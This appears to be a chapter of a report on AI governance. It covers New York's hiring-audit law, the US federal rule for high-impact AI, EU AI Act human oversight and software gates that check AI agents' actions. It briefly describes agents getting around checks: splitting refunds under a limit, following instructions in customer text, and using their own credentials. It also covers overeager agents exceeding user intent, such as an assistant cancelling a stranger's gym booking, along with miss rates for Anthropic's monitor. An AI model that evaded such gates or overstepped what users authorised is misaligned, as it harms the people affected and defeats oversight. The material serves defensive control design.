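Better enforcement would produce more audits, but many existing audits reveal little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Because employers set different cut-off scores, a pooled result may not describe what happens at any one of them. Gerchick and colleagues point out that an audit posted by an employer could contain none of that employer's data. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead, which in some audits consisted of scores from a random-number generator.

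Missing records are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move the results. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio of women's rate to men's would be 0.9. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/120 and the ratio 0.75. If all 20 were women who advanced, the ratio would be about 1.08. On the first, pessimistic assumption, which they accept is unlikely to hold, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

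Weak enforcement explains why the city found so few problems, but even full compliance would not require anyone to look at a rejected application again. If every employer in the city published an accurate audit of its own data, a rejected applicant could read that the tool selects women at 0.75 times the rate of men. That figure might embarrass the employer into changing the tool, which would help later applicants. The notice could help the current applicant, since it has to explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the law does not otherwise affect individual decisions.

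### The US federal rule for high-impact AI

The written rule for US federal agencies goes further. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, set it out in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for each such use, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and human oversight. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

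One of the practices covers individual decisions by requiring that the people affected have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". If agencies complied fully, a refused claimant would normally get this recourse, which Local Law 144 never offers. The claimant could not enforce it under the memo, however, because a footnote states that the memo creates no rights for the public. Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the 2024 memo that this one replaced had also required agencies to notify people and let them opt out.

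An agency can keep using high-impact AI without following all the practices if its chief AI officer waives a practice or certifies the use as a pilot of limited scale and duration. The agency can also determine that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision, in which case the use is not high-impact.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in agencies' inventories for 2025. Before the deadline, the inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the uses already deployed. Some of the safeguards may have existed without being reported, so this figure measures reporting more than practice.

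In April 2026, FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports very uneven results, including these:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
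| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
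| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |

The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had neither posted an update nor replied.

Labor's answer is the clearest sign that the threat of discontinuation worked, though it relies on the department's own account. Retirements elsewhere are harder to interpret. When Homeland Security finally posted its update in July, it had retired four AI uses since January. One was a score that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to predict who might abscond while their cases were pending. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, a Brookings researcher guesses that the score had not helped the agency as intended. If so, the rule had little to do with that retirement.

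Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department did not class as high-impact. Reclassifying a use is easier than waiving its requirements, so the rarity of waivers isn't strong evidence that agencies found the practices easy to meet. The chief AI officer has to recertify a waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. A determination that a use isn't high-impact goes to OMB only on request, needs no yearly renewal and removes all the minimum practices at once.

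Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them. In more than half of these cases, the stated reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Some downgrades may well be correct, since a search tool that finds a document for an official differs from a tool that recommends a refusal. But the agency that wants to use the tool also decides how to classify it.

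Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. The department's inventory is not detailed enough to show whether it misclassified any of them. As with New York employers, discretion over what the rule covers makes violations hard to detect.

In Homeland Security's July update, two agencies deleted safeguard entries for tools they had reclassified. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the entries it had already completed. ICE moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status and deleted its entries, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool to high-impact but marked the appeal process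 as not applicable. A policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that such a tool could take away someone's freedom to travel.

The high-impact boundary can also push agencies towards better review. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies on how to classify AI that screens or summarises job applications. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that such a use is generally not high-impact if officials examine the applicant's record independently and decide on that basis, but is high-impact if they merely ratify the output. An agency that wants to avoid the extra requirements has a reason to make its officials read the files. It also has a reason to claim that they do even if they don't, and the agency itself documents the determination.

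This evidence suggests a different problem from the one in New York. The federal practices would reach individual decisions if agencies applied them, so the main problem is that agencies don't fully comply and can easily move a use outside the rule. Enforcement also looks weak. Homeland Security had more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages of deployment but did not report on its safeguards until July, and some of its tools kept running in the meantime. However, a late report does not prove that the safeguards were missing, and the inventories do not show how many people asked for a review or how many decisions changed as a result.

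Homeland Security has since loosened its AI directive, which bans officials from relying solely on AI outputs to make arrests or deny government benefits, among other things. Unlike most documentation rules, these bans apply directly to the decision. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a September 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, including the bans, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

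### Passing a test without settling the case

An experiment at University College London shows how an organisation can test its system properly and still know little about a particular output. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions from the UK's Prime Minister's Questions into 21 policy topics. Yorke used eight reasonable set-ups, varying features such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning, and compared the results with human coders' labels.

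All eight set-ups were about equally accurate (68.2% to 70.3%), but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. Little of this variation seems random, since pairs of identical runs disagreed on only 2.78% of labels on average, although Yorke ran those repeats five months later. Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer, since all eight set-ups gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one.

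The same logic applies to the benefits office, although a misfiled parliamentary question doesn't deprive anyone of a benefit and a newer model might vary less. Two equally accurate set-ups could both meet a rule requiring 98% accuracy, but the 200 people wrongly refused might not be the same 200. The office's choice of set-up would decide the claim of anyone whom only one of them would refuse, and an accuracy test would give the office no reason to prefer either.

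Yorke also tested a rule that sends an output to a person if the model's extracted probability score is below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another. Applied to the benefits office's 2,000 monthly refusals, those rates would mean 18 reviews or 820. The rates differ partly because, when the model writes out its reasoning first, the software may read the score from a point in the text before the final answer. An office could therefore truthfully document that it sends all low-confidence refusals to a caseworker, even if caseworkers review almost none of its refusals.

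Yorke then examined 37 UK and EU documents that set out how public bodies or their suppliers should check AI. Both the UK and EU documents call for testing and oversight, but they do not consistently call for organisations to report whether answers change between set-ups or how outputs reach a reviewer. They also leave many of the measures and thresholds to the organisations. Some discretion is sensible because a hospital and a tax office need different tests, but it also lets an organisation improve its figures without improving its system. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, without changing any labels, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%.

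## Choosing where in a decision to place a control

Sending doubtful refusals to a caseworker helps claimants only if the caseworker sees each file in time and has the power to change the result. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, covers that power in some detail but sets no time limits. The article will apply to benefits systems from December 2027.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

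The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the provision as amended to 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These include risks from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

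Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system (such as a lock that keeps refusal notices from going out unreviewed), identify measures for the deployer to carry out (such as a rota of caseworkers), or do both. Splitting a decision among several agents doesn't avoid these duties. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Mondaq summarises them, linked systems count as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person.

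Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an output with less scrutiny than it deserves. "In any particular situation", they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to use a stop button or similar procedure to stop the system in a safe state, meaning that stopping does not itself cause harm.

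Article 14 does not define "disregard", "override" or "reverse". On a natural reading, a caseworker who disregards a refusal decides the claim as if the software had produced nothing, and one who overrides it replaces the refusal with an award. Reversing comes later and is less clear, because the overseer must be able to reverse "the output", which might mean only changing "refuse" to "award" in the records, without paying the arrears.

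Giving staff the power to override any refusal also does not require them to look at every refusal. A supplier could provide a working override function that nobody at the benefits office ever uses.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer independently missed 20% of false matches, both would miss only 4%, but they would still miss 20% if the second copied the first. Each reviewer may also leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind when they mapped the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers.

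The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception removes the second check in some of the cases where it matters most.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission forum, argues that Article 14 requires more than this for AI agents. On its reading, every consequential action needs a recorded decision to permit it, deny it or send it to a person. The text of Article 14 doesn't go that far, since only paragraph 5 makes human confirmation a condition of acting. The post also promotes a software tool for the purpose. Its engineering argument is still good. An agent might read data, export it and then delete the original. Each step could look harmless in a test before deployment, and only someone or something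 watching the sequence would recognise a theft.

### The deployer's duty to assign people

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Digital Omnibus left this sentence unchanged, as the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. For the benefits office, authority should mean that the reviewer can award the benefit.

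Support is the vaguest of these terms. It could reasonably include enough hours to read the files, but Article 26(2) gives no number. Under the next paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers remain free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures, so the office can choose its own shifts and staffing. But it can't drop a measure, because Article 26(1) requires it to use the system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions call for a review before each refusal, the office has to arrange one.

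### The draft standard on human oversight

A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, is meant to make these duties more specific. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as intended primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so its main audience is providers. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, shows which topics the standard covers but not how strict its requirements are.

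| Article 14 | Related headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | "Testing for automation bias" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | "Disregard"; "Override"; "Reverse" |
| Halt in a safe state | "Safe state transition" |
| Measures for the deployer to carry out | "Limitations on residual risk" |
| Two people confirm a biometric identification | "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs"; "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" |
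| No express counterpart | "Reaction timeframe"; "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention"; "Overload and conflict" |

The last row is the most useful for someone designing a control. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't mention reaction times or workloads. The draft has a clause on each, and it divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

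The standard is still a draft, so providers cannot yet rely on it. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. Two weeks later, it was still in development, according to the European Parliament's research service. Under CEN-CENELEC's accelerated procedure, a draft that passes the comment stage can skip the formal vote, and any comments are then left for the next version. If that happens here, the first edition could keep faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

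Other guidance is also unfinished. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed ISO/IEC 42105, an international guide to human oversight, as under development in July. The European Commission plans further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Those would not be binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

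### Is there time to intervene?

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They note that a delay in the warning signs limits the chance of intervening in time. For a single decision, the steps happen one after another, so their times add up. Intervention can prevent lasting harm only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until nobody can undo the effect*

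Detection time starts when the system produces its output and includes any time the case waits in a queue. Acting time includes the time a correction takes to reach the system that carries out the decision. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good result, because a reviewer can look at a mistake in time and still agree with it. Averages can also hide failures. If reviews average four days but one in ten takes twenty, the condition may fail for that tenth.

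These invented figures apply the condition to three decisions:

| | Benefit refusal | Refund | High-speed trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3 days until a caseworker opens the file | 6 minutes until a supervisor reads an alert | 0.2 seconds to notice a warning |
| Decide | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Act | 1 day to correct the payment run | 1 minute to cancel | 0.2 seconds to press a button |
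| Time until nobody can undo the effect | 14 days, when the payment is due | 30 minutes, when cancellation closes | 0.001 seconds, when the exchange executes the order |
| Enough time? | Yes | Yes, if an alert goes off | No |

How soon a benefit refusal must be reviewed depends on which effect the office counts. If it counts only the money, almost any review is in time. But a lost tenancy is permanent, so the office should use the date of the first missed payment as its deadline.

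The difficulty with refunds is their volume. A supervisor who spends two minutes on each case can check 30 an hour, which is 5% of the 600 refunds the agent handles in that time, so checking every refund would take 20 supervisors. If alerts flag more than 5% for one supervisor, the queue grows until cases wait longer than the 30 minutes available. The company can also gain time by holding each payment for an hour before sending it, which inconveniences most customers very little.

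A trading firm can't do the same, because waiting for a person would make each order too slow for high-speed trading. Selling the shares doesn't undo the purchase either, since the price may have moved. People can still set limits beforehand on the size of each order and the firm's total exposure, which software checks before sending an order. They can also stop the program after something goes wrong, but a program that sends 1,000 orders a second will send 20,000 in the 20 seconds a supervisor might take to understand the problem and stop it.

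If their names have their ordinary meanings, the draft standard's three kinds of measure differ mainly in how quickly they detect problems. Continuous monitoring can be fast, but Gaube and colleagues warn that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching. An alert can flag a case within seconds, but only for the kind of problem it was designed to find. Retrospective review is slower, but reviewers can look for problems nobody anticipated, and it still protects the current claimant if notices are held until the review is finished.

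### A procedure for choosing the control

The choice should be made separately for each kind of action, because one system may need several different controls. For example, the benefits software both awards and refuses benefits, and the refund agent handles refunds of $40 and of $900. The following steps lead to one of four choices: block by rule, hold for review, act and review afterwards, or do not automate.

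1. **Look for errors that a rule can identify with certainty.** A refund larger than the customer's original payment is wrong whatever the customer wrote. Block such actions by rule, and take everything else to the next step.
2. **Consider severity and reversibility.** Estimate what a wrong action would cost the person affected and whether anyone could fully repair the harm. If the harm is small, or easy to find and repair, let the system act and review its decisions afterwards.
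3. **For the rest, check the speed.** If the timing condition holds, or a tolerable delay would make it hold, a review is possible. If not, look for a limit that would make the worst loss acceptable, and return to the second step with that limit in place. If no such limit exists, do not automate the action.
4. **Check the volume.** Hold the action for review if there are enough reviewers for a busy month. If there are not, hire more or reduce the number of actions the system may propose. Otherwise, do not automate.

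Uncertainty affects all of these steps. *Article 14 at runtime* compares two actions, each with an estimated risk of 0.4, but with plausible ranges of 0.35 to 0.45 for the first and 0.15 to 0.85 for the second. The second deserves more caution because its risk could be far higher than 0.4. A new system with no track record also deserves more caution, so the office should review it more at first and less once it has measured how often the system is wrong. The model's own confidence score is a poor substitute for that measurement, because the share of flagged outputs varied so much between set-ups in Yorke's experiment.

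Applied to the examples, the procedure gives these results:

| Action | Deciding factor | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refund larger than the original payment | A rule can identify the error | Block by rule |
| $40 refund within policy | Small loss, high volume | Act and review a sample afterwards |
| $900 refund within policy | Larger loss, and a short delay does little harm | Hold for review |
| Benefit refusal | Serious harm, and enough time to prevent it | Hold for review |
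| High-speed trade within set limits | No time for review, but the limits cap the loss | Act and review afterwards |
| Accusing a claimant of fraud | Severe harm that an apology may not repair, and too few investigators to check every case | Do not automate |

The choice to review a $900 refund but not a $40 one is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong and a supervisor costs $30 an hour, so a two-minute review costs $1. Reviewing a $40 refund prevents an expected loss of at most 80 cents, less than the cost of the review. The break-even point is $50 if supervisors catch every error and $100 if they catch half. A $200 threshold therefore leaves some margin for supervisors missing errors.

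The same calculation can mislead the benefits office if it counts only its own money, because the claimant bears the relevant loss. If the benefit is worth $500 a month and one refusal in ten is wrong, each refusal costs the claimant an expected $50 in the first month alone, while a 12-minute review at $30 an hour costs $6.

Choosing not to automate can also mean taking a permission away from an agent. In the replies to *Article 14 at runtime*, Remy Wehrung asks why anyone would give one agent permission to read, export and delete data. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answers that nobody outside the company can check the reasons for granting permissions without a record of how the agent used them. Both points are fair, but Wehrung's question should come first. If the agent doesn't need to export data, removing that permission is easier and more reliable than watching every export.

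### The staffing sum

A caseworker who has 150 hours a month for reviews and spends 12 minutes on each case can handle 750 cases a month. The earlier risk-register example used a slower pace (15 minutes a file) and fewer hours (125 a month).

| What the office reviews | Hours a month | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 claims | 2,000 | About 13 |
| Only the 2,000 refusals | 400 | About 2.7 |

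The cheaper option saves more than ten salaries, but it still needs three people. With only two, the office reviews 1,500 refusals a month and falls 500 behind. Those 500 files are ten days' work for the two caseworkers, so the wait grows from three days to 13 after a month. Correcting the payment takes another day, which uses up the office's 14 days, and the timing condition fails even though each review still takes only 12 minutes.

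Reviewing only refusals also leaves 8,000 approvals unchecked. The example has so far assumed that every approval is right, but an approved claim can still have the wrong amount. Suppose the software makes 3% of awards too low, perhaps because it overlooks a child or counts the same income twice. That would affect 240 people a month, more than the 200 who are wrongly refused. Even a perfect review of every refusal would not help them, and they may not complain, because an approval letter gives them little reason to check the amount. Awards that are too high would also go unnoticed until the office asked for the money back.

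Three caseworkers have 450 hours between them, which leaves 50 after the refusals. In that time they can check a random sample of 250 approvals and should find seven or eight low awards. The other 230 or so people would remain underpaid that month. The sample would give only a rough estimate of the rate of low awards, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%. The caseworkers would also drop the sample first in a busy month, because 2,300 refusals would take 460 hours, more than they have.

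The sample is still worth doing because it can show the office which other approvals to review. If most of the low awards involve irregular earnings, the office can also hold approvals of claims with irregular earnings for review. With 400 such claims a month, that would take another 80 hours, or about half of one caseworker's time.

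## Checking an action against rules before it takes effect

No supervisor can check a refund every six seconds, but software can compare each proposed refund with a set of rules in a fraction of a second. A gate is a check that a proposed action must pass before a person or system carries it out. It can allow the action, block it or send it to a person. Blocking by rule and holding for review both require a gate.

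### Intercepting, deciding and enforcing

The gate goes between the agent's output and the commitment, when software sends the instruction to the payment system. A $40 refund would pass through it like this:

1. The agent proposes the refund in a structured request containing the order number, the amount and the customer's account.
2. An interception component catches the request before it reaches the payment system.
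3. A decision component compares the request with the company's rules and returns a verdict: allow, block or hold.
4. An enforcement component carries out the verdict. It sends the instruction to the payment system, returns a refusal to the agent, or puts the request in a supervisor's queue.

The decision component should take its facts from the company's own records. Suppose the agent misreads a $40 order as a $400 one and requests a $400 refund. If the decision component relies on the order value in the agent's request, it repeats the agent's mistake and the refund looks correct. A lookup in the order database would show that the customer paid $40.

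Also, only the enforcement component may hold the credentials for refunds, meaning the password or digital key that the payment system accepts. An agent with its own copy can send payments directly, so the gate checks only the payments that the agent sends through it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls this voluntary compliance. It argues that only enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the check, supports guarantees anyone can verify. Even those guarantees assume that the agent stays inside the environment the company controls, which is harder to ensure if the agent can write and run its own code.

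SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym presumably never meant to let members cancel each other's places, but its booking system did not enforce this. It did not check who had the right to cancel a reservation, so the assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not restore it.

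A supervisor's approval needs protection too. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who keep approval outside the agent and tie it to an exact amount, recipient and account. If a supervisor approves $80 and the agent then requests $800, the enforcement component rejects the payment because the amounts don't match. Each approval should also work only once, so that the agent can't pay the $80 twice.

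Some agent suppliers give customers only a log of what the agent has done. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a log allows checks only after the agent has acted. But a company that rents such an agent can still put a gate in front of its own payment system, provided it keeps that system's credentials itself.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not enforcement

The simplest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model receives as instructions. An instruction such as "Never refund more than $100 without approval" makes the agent less likely to propose a large refund, but Kaptein and colleagues stress that a prompt has no mechanism for stopping the refund if the agent proposes it anyway. If 200 customers a day ask for refunds above $100 and the agent follows the instruction 99% of the time, two large refunds a day still go out without approval.

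The customer's message also reaches the model as text, and if it contains instructions, the agent may follow those instead. A gate that compares the amount with a limit doesn't have this weakness, because nothing in the conversation changes the comparison.

Agents can also interpret the same written rule differently. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with the same rules file, and one interpreted a line differently from the other three. That agent passed every time with a neutral file of the same length, which suggests that the rule's wording caused the problem. The experiment tested only one model per agent and did not cover supervised work or long tasks, so it does not establish a general failure rate for prompts.

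It is still useful to include the refund policy in the agent's prompt, because the agent then proposes fewer refunds that the gate has to block. This saves time for supervisors and customers.

### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Refund example | What the gate needs besides the request |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may issue refunds but not delete orders | The agent's identity |
| Amount or rate limit | No more than $30,000 in refunds an hour | A running total |
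| Required precondition | No refund for a returned item until the warehouse has scanned it | The warehouse's records |
| Sequence | No refund to a bank account that the agent has just changed | The agent's earlier actions |

Permissions are the simplest and strictest kind of check. An agent without permission to delete orders can't delete any, whatever the reason. But permissions usually take no account of what the agent did earlier. An agent that may read the customer database and send email can leak the database, although each permission is reasonable on its own.

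Like pre-trade controls in finance, limits cap a loss without identifying which action is wrong. If a fault made the refund agent pay $100 every six seconds, it would pay out $60,000 an hour. An hourly limit of $30,000 would stop it after 30 minutes. That limit is $6,000 above the usual hourly total, but a busy sale could still reach it and delay genuine refunds.

A precondition makes one event depend on another. Under the benefits office's rewritten register entry, for example, no refusal notice goes out until a caseworker has opened the file and recorded a decision. The gate can check exactly whether the caseworker has done both.

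Sequence rules need the most information. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads financial data while preparing a report and then emails the report outside the company. To catch such leaks, one of their sample rules gives each data source a sensitivity level and scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive source the agent has used. If that source is rated 6 out of 10, the message scores 0.6. The company decides which scores require a block or a review.

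To enforce such a rule, the gate can store a few facts, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has given approval, and update them after every action instead of rereading the agent's whole history. Rules that span several agents need a shared record. If one agent works on a confidential deal and another trades shares, a gate that follows only one of them can't detect that information has passed between them.

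### One refund split into three

Suppose the company wants a supervisor to approve every refund above $100. As pseudocode, the rule is:

```
when the agent requests a refund:
    if amount > $100:
        hold for a supervisor
    otherwise:
        allow
```

A customer is owed $240 for three returned items. If the agent requests three refunds of $80, each passes the check and no supervisor sees any of them. The agent may not be trying to evade the rule, since refunding each item separately is a natural way to do the job. But a customer who isn't owed the $240 could get it in the same way.

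The repair is to apply the limit to a total:

```
when the agent requests a refund:
    total = amount + refunds sent or pending
            for this customer in the past 30 days
    if total > $100:
        hold for a supervisor
    otherwise:
        allow
```

The first $80 goes out. The gate holds the second and third requests because they bring the total to $160 and then $240. A customer can now receive at most $100 in any 30 days without a review.

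The total has to include pending refunds because requests can arrive together. If two $80 requests come in at the same moment and the gate checks both before updating the total, each appears to be the customer's first. The gate has to add the first amount to the total before it checks the second.

The company also has to decide whether to total refunds by order or by customer. If it totals them by order, a customer with five orders could receive $500 without review. Totaling them by customer prevents that, but it also means holding the second refund of an honest customer who returns two $60 items in a month.

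### Proposals for writing rules that software can check

Companies usually keep their rules in contracts, policies and staff manuals, which an automated check can't apply directly. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file that would accompany each deployed agent. Each rule specifies the actor, the action, its target, a condition and one of three outcomes: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. The file also lists the evidence to log and can set the dates between which it is valid.

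The main example is an agent that makes bank payments in the UK. It may pay without approval if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted, there is no sanctions match, the payee is not new and the amount is at most £2,000. A high risk score, or a payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee, requires escalation. A failed identity check or a sanctions match means the payment is denied.

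These three rules leave gaps. A payment of £500 to a new payee, with everything else in order, fails the condition for automatic payment but is too small for escalation, and the denial rule doesn't apply either. The paper prints only a selection of the card's rules, so another may cover this case. But any gate needs a default for actions that match no rule, and for payments, blocking or holding them is safer than allowing them. The gate also needs an order of precedence, because a payment with both a high risk score and a sanctions match fits two rules with different effects.

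Mavračić's evidence is a program that validates the cards and a set of worked examples from banking, medical triage and military planning. The program catches errors such as a missing section or an expiry date before the start date, but it can't determine whether £2,000 is a sensible limit. The examples are not a trial in a working bank. The proposal also allows the agent to interpret and enforce its own card. Kaptein and colleagues would call this voluntary compliance, so a payments company should have a separate gateway apply the card.

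Not every rule should be enforced by a check before an action takes effect, and *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a method for sorting them. The designer first restates a general aim as a specific control, naming the actor, the action, what it affects, the precondition, the possible verdicts, the evidence to keep and the person responsible. For example, "control our spending" might become a rule that a purchasing agent can't place an order above €5,000 without human approval, with the approval record stored and the head of purchasing responsible for the rule.

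The designer then judges whether software can enforce the control while the agent is running. Software enforcement suits a control if the harm must be stopped before it occurs, the necessary facts are available in time, the rule is exact and applying it takes little judgment. The €5,000 limit clearly meets these conditions, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. Koch has not tested the method in practice, but it would keep a company from promising to automatically enforce a requirement that software cannot check.

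Kaptein and colleagues provide the most general theory. In their framework, each rule takes the agent's identity, its actions so far, the proposed action and any shared records, and returns the probability that the action would break the rule. The gate combines the results into the probability that the action breaks at least one rule:

*v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)*

If one rule returns 0.1 and another 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. This calculation is exact only if the risks are independent. Two rules that react to the same suspicious bank account might each return 0.2 and produce a combined score of 0.36, although the real risk is still 0.2.

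The organisation then sets a limit on expected violations and tries to complete as much useful work as possible within it. Without the second aim, it could simply block every action. The framework requires the rules to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same score and an auditor can reproduce a verdict. The paper is conceptual, reports no experiments and acknowledges that estimating the probabilities is an unsolved problem. Most of its sample rules avoid this problem by returning only 0 or 1.

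*Governance-as-Code* did test its proposal on working systems. It turns parts of the AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks, most of which examine a system rather than its individual actions. One check, however, requires the software to pause irreversible actions until a person approves them. On a chatbot that gave regulated advice, the checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found. This took 18 hours of work instead of 72, including 14 hours of human review of the failures. The result is evidence that the checks make audits less work, but the test did not measure whether customers received better advice.

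### Singapore's framework for financial agents

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with banks and technology companies. It puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components:

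- Agent identity matches each request to a registered agent before any other check.
- The controls repository stores the rules, which can come from law, company policy, product terms or the customer's own instructions.
- The disposition engine compares the action with the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
- The audit log records every verdict in a form that reveals later tampering.

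"Observe" lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring. This suits the $40 refund, where the company acts first and reviews a sample later.

According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can install SAFR in two ways. The agent can produce a record for checking before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway is the better choice for an existing agent that the firm doesn't want to rebuild, and it depends less on the agent to comply. If the agent produces the records, the firm must ensure that the payment system rejects any request without a valid one.

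Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and several other firms contributed examples covering uses such as payments and wealth management. These are useful demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence than an independent trial because they come from the industry that developed the framework. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so a bank in Singapore can choose a different design.

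### Anthropic's gate for its coding agent

An exact rule can compare an amount with $100, but it can't determine whether "clean up my old files" authorises an agent to delete a shared folder. Some gates therefore use a second AI model to make the decision. Anthropic introduced one for its coding agent, Claude Code, on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August the company said the gate would become the default on most of its subscription plans.

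Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without a check by the second model. It checks most other actions in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it then reasons about the action before giving a verdict. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad action.

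After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, stop the agent and bring in the user. If no user is available, the program ends.

Anthropic measured the gate's errors on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
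|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more overeager actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

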